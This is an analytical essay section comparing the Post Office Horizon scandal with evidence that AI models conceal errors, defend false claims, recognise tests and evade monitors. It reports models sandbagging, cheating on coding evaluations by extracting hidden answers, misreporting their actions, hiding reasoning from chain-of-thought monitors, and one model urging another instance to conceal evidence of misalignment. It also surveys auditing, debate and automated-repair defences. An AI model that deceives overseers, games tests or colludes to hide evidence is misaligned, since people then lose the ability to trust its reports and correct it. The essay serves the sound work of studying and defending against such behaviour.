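Deceptions by people with more skill or power seem to last longer. The median espionage intrusion went undetected almost nine times as long as the median intrusion overall. In ACFE's cases, the median fraud lasted 8 months if committed by an ordinary employee, 14 months if by a manager and 23 months if by an owner or executive. Senior people can override checks and alter more of the records. Their staff may also be afraid to report them, so the difference is not all due to better concealment.

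Concealment depends partly on choosing where to hide. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in its overall median largely to intruders who stayed longer, often in devices at the edge of a network that lack the usual monitoring. A capable AI might likewise confine its misconduct to systems that nobody logs. This would lower p, the chance of exposure per act in the earlier model of concealment.

Skill at hiding a fault helps less when the harm itself leaves evidence. A better programmer could probably have removed the delay that Freund noticed, because the XZ backdoor did not need to slow anything down. Volkswagen's cheat, however, was meant to avoid fully cleaning the exhaust on the road, so anyone who measured the exhaust there could find the nitrogen oxides, however skilled the engineers were. Similarly, if an AI diverted money every month, the money would be missing even if the AI falsified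 the accounts well. An AI that had hidden one bad test result might leave no comparable evidence.

A capable deceiver could also plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake and then leave it alone. If the imitation were good enough, investigators would have no more clues than they had with Heartbleed, and researchers might even count the flaw as an accident. Some of the bugs in the kernel data could be such flaws. This partly supports the premise that the ability to deceive never shortens a fault's life, because an AI that can imitate an accident can expect its flaw to last about as long as a real one. The flaw would then stay the same whatever investigators did, and how long it lasted would depend on how hard people were looking for ordinary bugs.

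## Evidence that AI systems conceal errors, defend them and shape evidence

So far, people have done all the concealing, but the argument from Horizon depends on AI systems doing it. Its third premise is that a misaligned AI could conceal its errors, argue that it was right and shape the evidence, and that it would. The first claim is about ability, meaning what a model can do when someone instructs it to or sets up a situation that rewards it, and the second is about disposition, meaning what the model does when nobody has asked. A model can have the ability without the disposition.

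Researchers test a model's ability to deceive by telling it to deceive and seeing whether it succeeds. They test its disposition to deceive by giving it ordinary work, or something similar, and counting how often it deceives anyone. Many of the most alarming results come from tests of ability.

### Hidden and misreported actions

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. They trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting, and the models took fewer covert actions in tests. But the training also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness alone reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary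 use.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a year later, seemed better able to conceal its behaviour but less inclined to do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being detected when researchers told it to. When they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. It was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that when researchers told models to answer one question while reasoning about something else, only Astra managed it.

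Yet Astra appeared to misbehave less than Sol when nobody had told it to misbehave. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Flags can fall because a model misbehaves less or because monitors catch a smaller share of its misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 1,000 times and the monitors caught 80 per cent, producing 800 flags. If Astra received 400 flags, it might have misbehaved 500 times with the monitors still catching 80 per cent, or 1,000 times with the monitors catching only 40 per cent.

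OpenAI prefers the first explanation, which has some support. Astra's evasions came largely from tests where it was told to evade, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text. The monitors would also have had to become much worse to explain the whole fall. But monitors that a model can sometimes evade can't show by themselves which explanation is right. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the model's safety documents, calls fewer attempts together with better hiding "exactly the scary combination".

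There is some evidence of models hiding misconduct without being instructed to. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed incidents that OpenAI had recorded with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of them, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Of all the behaviour described here, this comes closest to an adversarial fault, because the model was trying to prevent discovery. METR doesn't report how many attempts there were or whether any worked.

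Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model misled testers about what it had and had not done. None of these accounts gives a rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

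OpenAI has yet to establish the cause. One clue is that the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permissions. Training that rewards an agent for completing work may also reward it for reporting that the work is complete, whether or not it is. If that happened here, the model could have misreported its work without any long-term plan to protect itself.

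### Arguing for wrong answers

An AI that misreports an action may also defend the report. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 model, without being asked to deceive anyone, claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code, and justified the claims when users questioned them.

An earlier experiment suggests how training can produce such behaviour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. They compared the answers of two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming, before and after this training. For the questions, they used rewards that imitated human judgements. For programming, they observed that people checking code usually ran two or three simple tests, then rewarded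 programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

The researchers then asked 35 people to judge answers about the passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. People approved the models' work more often after the models' training, by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct.

More importantly, people approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 41.0 per cent of its answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. With a different reward for the same task, the approval rate rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. For incorrect programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read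 but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

These errors are passive by the definitions used here, because a faulty program doesn't change when a suspicious evaluator writes a third test. But training had already selected for errors that the usual checks would miss, so the evaluators faced some of the difficulties of an adversarial fault even though there was no adversary. Wentworth feared something similar from training that rewards errors raters overlook.

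The models in this experiment are now very old. Evaluators also had only three minutes to check a claim against a passage of several thousand words, so the result is more relevant to busy helpline staff than to forensic accountants.

Later work suggests that the problem persisted as models improved. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether it states them truthfully). Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied when the test pressured them to. In 2026, according to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

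The harm a false defence does depends on whether people believe it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 1,192 Americans in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", then saw an AI's verdict and could revise the rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

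False AI verdicts on news headlines misled people more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusion, so close reading may help.

GPT-3, an early model, wrote the deceptive explanations because the researchers prompted it to justify false verdicts. They also discarded its weaker attempts, to test deceptive explanations at their most effective. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model is disposed to deceive. The paper also mistakenly marks as true one of its example trivia statements, that a plane's black box is black. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the explanation it labels deceptive is correct. One bad item would not overturn the result, but it shows how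 easily a confident explanation can get past people who are checking for false ones.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with people who argue professionally or as a hobby. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and took place between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

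| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

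The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. How much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up.

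The last finding weakens the case for relying on a manager to see through an AI's excuses. But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

Whether persuasion lasts matters more for correcting some decisions than others. If one conversation with an AI persuades a manager to close a complaint, the complaint stays closed even if the effect on the manager fades. The Post Office had to defend Horizon for years to MPs, journalists and judges who also heard from the other side, so an AI in its place would have had to persuade people repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

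The experiments also tested persuasion about policy, where few participants had direct evidence of their own. None involved an AI defending its own mistakes to someone with direct evidence of them, such as a subpostmaster who had just counted the cash. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, so it might also be smaller with a subpostmaster, who knows her own till well. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the results show a strong ability to persuade but not a disposition to use it.

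### Tests that models recognise or cheat

Volkswagen's engineers had to store profiles of the official emissions tests so that their software could recognise one. A language model may recognise a test from its wording or from details that seem artificial, without anyone having planned it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the model's work, rather than about the task. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning and makes the test result misleading, as a student does by writing what the examiner likes without understanding it.

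OpenAI counts only metagaming that appears in the chain of thought, but a model could recognise a test without writing about it. This would be a particular problem with Astra because of its control over what it writes. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish that it is reliable across settings.

Even written signs that a model knows it is being tested can be hard to interpret. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found this model mentioned being in a test more often than its recent predecessors did. Data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic thought those data were wrong. Awareness also matters only if it changes behaviour, and the experiment by Apollo and OpenAI found that models which noticed a test did behave better.

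Cheating affects the evidence in a different way. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, from a few minutes long to a full day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

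| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If testers leave out the six tasks on which it cheated, the rate is 50 per cent, but it is based on only four results.

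METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. The cheating had not led METR to believe anything false, but it made the main test much less informative.

The consequences of a test failing in this way depend on who bears the burden of proof. METR responded by withholding its confidence. English courts in the Horizon cases presumed that the computer was working, so a lack of good evidence counted against the defendant. Under such a rule, an AI could benefit from spoiling a record even if it could not tell what a convincing false one would look like.

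METR also found Sol's misconduct reassuring in one respect. The behaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI had found and shared it, so METR thought OpenAI was more likely to detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable but awkward, since a fall in recorded misconduct could then mean either that models were behaving better or that they were hiding more. METR says that telling the difference would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't usually get before a release.

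People also controlled some of the evidence in this case. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Developers often decide how much of the record outsiders see, whether or not a model has altered it.

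### How often models deceive unprompted

In ordinary use, serious deception appears to be uncommon. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 to be broadly well aligned, with "low rates of undesirable behavior" in testing. When OpenAI used one of its models to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, deception was among the most common kinds of misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. This doesn't mean that deception was common across the runs. At that scale, though, even a rate of one in every 10,000 runs would mean 1,000 deceptions in ten million runs.

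Rates also depend on how researchers set up a test. METR warns that its prompts and the wording of its tasks may have affected how often Sol cheated. Many earlier studies trained or instructed models to deceive. Wen and colleagues found that a detection method that was almost perfect on a model trained to write flawed code on cue did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Deception that researchers plant may therefore differ from deception that arises by accident, and an alarming result from a contrived test may exaggerate the risk or miss the part that matters.

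Developers have drawn fairly favourable overall conclusions from this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rated the alignment risk from its most capable generally available model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low" and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In September the company rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", which is slightly worse if both ratings use the same scale.

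Such ratings depend on judgments about both a model's disposition and its abilities. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, claimed that the model had no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals and that it could not undermine Anthropic's assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough on complex tasks. The second claim becomes harder to defend as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra, which is not an Anthropic model, could underperform undetected when instructed to, which suggests how models might become able to undermine such assessments.

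*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's assessment of the model is more reassuring than the evidence supports. It argues that some of the tests may not measure what they are supposed to, that the model may recognise them as tests, and that very similar models judge the results. According to the paper, these problems make the "very low" rating less certain, but they don't show that a higher one would be right, and none of them shows by itself that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

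The ratings also concern catastrophic risk, which is a different question from the one Horizon raises. Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 remained low, but an AI could quietly misreport a few hundred benefit claims a month without coming close to a catastrophe in that sense. Horizon ruined lives for twenty years, and its catastrophic risk would probably have been rated very low too.

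A low overall rate of deception is also compatible with the third premise, which concerns only misaligned AI systems. If one employee in a thousand steals, and 89 per cent of thieves try to conceal it, as in the fraud examiners' cases, then fewer than one employee in a thousand is hiding a theft, but an employer who has a thief on the staff should still expect concealment. We don't have the equivalent figure for misaligned AI, because most of the published rates are averages over all of a model's work.

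The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI systems could conceal and defend errors better than the claim that they would. Models can mislead monitors and persuade people when told to. Without being told to, they sometimes misreport their work or cheat on a test, apparently to complete the task. Apart from Sol's attempts to get another instance to hide evidence, there is little evidence of a model protecting the same fault over time and adapting as investigators make progress, as Volkswagen's engineers did.

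### What each ability would have done for Horizon

Concealment would have mattered most at the stage of noticing, though it would have worked better on Fujitsu's engineers than on subpostmasters. A subpostmaster who had counted her cash knew about the shortfall whatever the software reported, but the engineers depended on support tickets. If an AI had handled the support calls and misreported them, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly misreported its own actions, the engineers might have had no list of known errors to read. Noticing was quick in the real case, so an AI could have made it much slower.

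Shaping evidence would have made it hardest to establish whether the software or the subpostmaster was at fault. Detailed audit data cleared the subpostmaster at Lepton in the dispute over a telephone bill. If an AI had been able to alter that data as well as the usual records, he would have needed proof from outside the system, such as the receipt that saved Mrs Burke, and customers have little reason to keep receipts for their postmaster's benefit.

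The Post Office hardly needed a persuasive AI to help it deny Horizon's faults, because it already had lawyers, expert witnesses and a strong wish to believe that the software worked. Persuasion would have made more difference in an honest organisation, where a manager might otherwise have listened to the first few complaints. Even at the stage of getting the faults acknowledged, altered evidence would probably have been a greater danger than persuasion. It is hard to see how the claimants could have won in the High Court if the software had been secretly editing Fujitsu's tickets and error log.

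The ability to recognise a test matters most for repair. When a fix worked on a test system, Fujitsu's engineers could expect it to work much the same way in a branch. That expectation failed with Volkswagen's recalled cars, and California's regulator had to test them again to find that the software update had not solved the problem. If an AI recognised the second test as well, the regulator would have to catch the misbehaviour in ordinary use.

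## How the same abilities can expose errors

The reply to the argument from Horizon, that the abilities an AI would use to hide faults could also help people find them, contains four claims:

1. Investigators can question an AI and rerun it, whereas nobody could ask Horizon anything.
2. They can read the AI's reasoning.
3. AI can find and help repair faults that people have missed, both in ordinary software and in other AI systems.
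4. AI can report a fault, or argue the victims' case to people with the power to act.

Only the last claim deals directly with acknowledgement, the stage that took longest at the Post Office.

The earlier model of concealment gives a sense of how much help investigators would need. In that model, people find a passive fault at a rate of h a year, and concealment removes a share c of that rate. Suppose AI tools multiply the rate by k. If we ignore the chance that an act of concealment exposes the AI, the average time to discovery becomes

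T = 1 / (kh(1 − c)).

This is shorter than 1/h, the time for a passive fault without AI tools, only if k(1 − c) is greater than 1. If concealment removes half the rate, the tools have to more than double it. If concealment removes 90 per cent and the tools only triple the rate, the average time with h at 0.10 rises from 10 years to 33. We don't have values of k or c for any real deployment, but experiments with planted faults show how well faults can be concealed and detected.

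### Questioning a model

An alignment audit is a search for a model's hidden aims. Researchers test these audits by planting an aim themselves, so that they can check the investigators' answers. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden aim in a model and had teams search for it.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, experimented on a public replica of that model. The replica had learned to exploit invented biases in the system that scored its answers during training. One bias favoured answers that gave a country's population in brackets, even when this was irrelevant. The replica had also been trained not to admit to exploiting the biases, and it never did when asked to review its own answers. When an ordinary version of the same underlying model reviewed the answers, it flagged 46.1 per cent of those that exploited a bias.

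Dietz and colleagues then added what they call an honest persona, a small set of extra parameters that stays off while the model answers, then switches on to review the answer. Because it runs inside the same network, it can draw on the internal states that produced the answer. The persona flagged 96.6 per cent of the biased answers, although its training examples contained none of the invented biases. It wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of the unbiased ones.

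Half of the answers in this test were biased. If only one in a thousand were biased, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag 966 biased answers in every million, along with nearly 47,000 unbiased ones. About 98 per cent of the flags would be wrong. Investigators could use the flags to decide where to look, but treating a flag as proof would repeat the Post Office's mistake of treating shortfalls as proof of guilt.

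Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The agent named the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with its best tool. That tool used another model to write many fragments of text, which the model being tested then continued outside the usual chat format.

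Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its secret. The best tool worked in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from examples and then received the stronger training not to confess, the tool's advantage over plain conversation largely disappeared. This makes it hard to estimate how well an audit would work on a real misaligned AI, because its developers wouldn't know how it had acquired its aims.

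All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the test could not show whether the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, also tested for false positives. Auditors were given five models, two of which secretly underperformed in tests. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three of the others. In a second round, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

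Training was much better at correcting deliberate underperformance than at detecting it. Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that kind of test. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not deliberately underperforming, so the auditors could not rely on it to identify the ones that were. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use it to remove any possible underperformance.

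A developer could do this to every model without working out which ones needed it, and so skip the steps of noticing and attribution. Fujitsu's engineers, by contrast, had to find a bug before they could fix it. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own aims may be harder to correct than one that researchers have trained to underperform.

Another option is to question a copy of the model. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a fresh model to imitate the answers that each of 14 secretive models from AuditBench gave to everyday requests. Under the most direct questioning, the originals admitted their behaviour 22 per cent of the time on average. The copies averaged 65 per cent, with each measured at the point in training when it admitted the behaviour most often.

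One of the original models became peppier as a conversation went on. Its copy had learned only from single replies, which cannot show a change over a conversation, yet at its peak the copy described the habit more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers think that copies learn a secret faster than they learn to keep it. When they copied a model with no secret, the copy rarely confessed to anything except two behaviours that models tend to claim under pressure anyway.

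Most of the method's gain disappeared when the copy started from a different base model, or when the original had received the stronger training against confession. Prasanna and colleagues also note that no existing test model reliably plans how to evade an audit, so they could not try the method on the kind of misaligned AI that worries them most.

In work from December 2025, which Dietz and colleagues summarise, OpenAI tried to make the original model more forthcoming by training it to add a confession after its main answer. Training rewarded the confession for honesty and scored the answer separately, so a model lost no reward by admitting that it had taken a shortcut. The confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. But a model can confess only to what it recognises as wrong, so an AI that miscounted a branch's cash without realising it would honestly report no error.

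Investigators can also learn more from questioning an AI because they can rerun it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits of up to 60 turns in which a leading model acts as the auditor and simulates every tool the tested model uses. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Beam's developers ran 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios and discarded any audit in which the tested model seemed to realise it was being tested. This removes some misleadingly good behaviour, but audits in which the model recognised the test without showing it would remain in the results.

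### Reading the reasoning

Monitoring a chain of thought works best on misconduct that a model has to plan in writing. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test, a monitor can flag the plan before anyone looks at the code. OpenAI has said that this kind of monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo. By contrast, Horizon's transaction logs did not record why the software had duplicated a transaction.

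The advantage is already shrinking. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output.

OpenAI found no reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be limited largely to tasks that need little reasoning. A model that cannot disguise a complicated plan still has to write it where a monitor can read it. This is less reassuring for a fault like Horizon's than for an elaborate attack, because leaving a complaint out of a summary or reporting a failed cash transfer as complete takes hardly any planning.

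Developers' design choices affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

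OpenAI now monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, including the chain of thought. It also says its results show that audits need to look beyond the chain of thought. Counting readable reasoning as an advantage over Horizon therefore means assuming that companies will preserve it, even when a less readable design is more efficient.

### Finding old bugs

The best evidence that AI can shorten the life of a passive fault comes from computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which is seven years longer than the time between Horizon's introduction and the High Court's judgment.

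Another vulnerability, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. The program divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 marks a position that doesn't belong to any slice yet. This causes no trouble in ordinary videos, which have only a few slices per frame. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them has the number 65,535. The program then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes to memory it should not touch.

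Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the problem, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Those tools mostly try random inputs and check for crashes, and a random video is very unlikely to have the exact number of slices that triggers the bug. Mythos could read the code, identify a possible bug and build a test for it. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

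Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. A standard tool can show whether a program has accessed memory it shouldn't, so the model's false reports waste little time. When the team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, all were real.

Repair was much slower. At the time of the announcement, the software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities. People had to check the most serious reports before disclosing them, and the maintainers then had to fix the code. FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for sending working patches with its reports, which saves maintainers some of that work. Even so, a model that finds thousands of bugs in a few weeks can leave people with months of work.

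### Horizon's bugs and a modern investigator

A false shortfall doesn't crash anything, so we can't infer directly from the security results how well AI would have found Horizon's errors. It would have needed some rule about what correct accounts look like, for example that one delivery of cash should appear once. With such a rule and access to Fujitsu's records, it would have had a fair chance of finding them.

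The Dalmellington bug left a pattern that an AI could have looked for, because it recorded the same amount several times in a row. An AI that compared incidents across branches might have found the bug in 2010, when most of the incidents happened, instead of 2015. It might also have found the suspense account bug a year earlier by following up the first branches' complaints. It would have added little on the Callendar Square bug, because Fujitsu's staff already knew about the problem.

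So Fujitsu could have used AI to remove some bugs years earlier without changing what the Post Office told the courts. AI could have made a bigger difference if the subpostmasters had been able to use it. Mythos can also find flaws in programs without seeing their source code, and the first version of Horizon ran partly on computers in the branches. A defendant's expert with a copy of that software might have been able to find and reproduce a bug without Fujitsu's error log.

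A bug that an expert could reproduce in front of a jury would have been evidence against the presumption that the computer was working. The prosecution would have had to answer it, even though it would not have proved that the bug caused the defendant's shortfall. Searching for such a bug would also have been cheap compared with the £46 million the claimants later spent on litigation.

APM's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, an article for project managers, is much less optimistic. It argues that an AI trained on the Post Office's internal data in 2005 would have learned to blame shortfalls on individuals, because the organisation had consistently interpreted them that way. The AI's output would then have made the same accusations seem more authoritative. The article reports no experiment, but a model that learns to predict investigators' verdicts will learn the wrong ones along with the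 right ones.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, traces the Post Office's own failure to checks that likewise took Horizon's output as the truth.

The danger in APM's example comes from the choice of records. By 2005, Fujitsu's tickets described faults that could produce false shortfalls. An AI that had read both the tickets and the Post Office's case files would have had good reason to doubt the verdicts. But someone would have had to give it the tickets, which the people in charge of the case files had little wish to see.

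### AI that repairs AI

Fixing a model's behaviour usually means retraining it, and finding a method that works can take researchers a long time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for these methods. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known problems in other models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, testing methods and building on one another's results.

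The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model gave honest answers 40 per cent of the time and a method raised this to 70 per cent, the method closed (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from several tests by taking their geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on one test and none of it on another scored √(0.5 × 0) = 0, so the agents could not score well by succeeding on one test and neglecting the rest.

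For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had submitted ideas for.

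The contest favored the agents. The people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. Still, the agents cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

This work could speed up repairs once people know what is wrong and can measure it. It would help less with a fault nobody has noticed, because the agents in these experiments had ready-made tests to work towards. The models they repaired were also small, and none was trying to keep its behaviour.

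Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. A few agents concealed a forbidden step, such as using test data, so that their method would pass review. A helper that hides a shortcut could report that it had repaired a fault when it had not. A misaligned helper might do this to protect the fault, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently tried to do when it asked another instance to conceal evidence.

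The reviewer that approved the agents' code was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If an agent classifies a trick as harmless, a reviewer running the same model may well do so too. People have the same difficulty when they check their own work, which is why companies hire outside auditors.

### Reporting and arguing

An AI that finds a fault might also tell someone. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025, described tests in which the model reported apparent fraud. An AI with that inclination on the Post Office's helpline would have heard from subpostmasters all over the country, and could have told each caller that others had the same problem. Subpostmasters had to wait until 2009 to learn this from Computer Weekly.

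But an AI inclined to report fraud can accuse the wrong people if its evidence is misleading. In 2005 Horizon's accounts showed money missing from many branches, and each time a subpostmaster had been in charge of it. An AI that trusted the accounts would have suspected the subpostmasters of fraud, and might have reported them faster than the Post Office's investigators did.

Debate is meant to protect against one-sided evidence of this kind. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. A judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when the opposing model points it out.

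The newest experiment supports this for human judges, though the benefit was modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half of them started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

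Weaker AI models gained less from judging debates. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85 to 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall may have been due to chance. Combining several people's votes raised their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but adding more AI judges made no significant difference.

One likely reason is that similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose that five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time, no better than one judge, if they all make the same errors. Likewise, five auditors that are copies of one model could all miss a fault that a single different model would catch.

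Carro and colleagues compared panels of similar models with mixed panels, though they did not measure shared errors directly. When similar models deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In mixed panels, the opposite happened.

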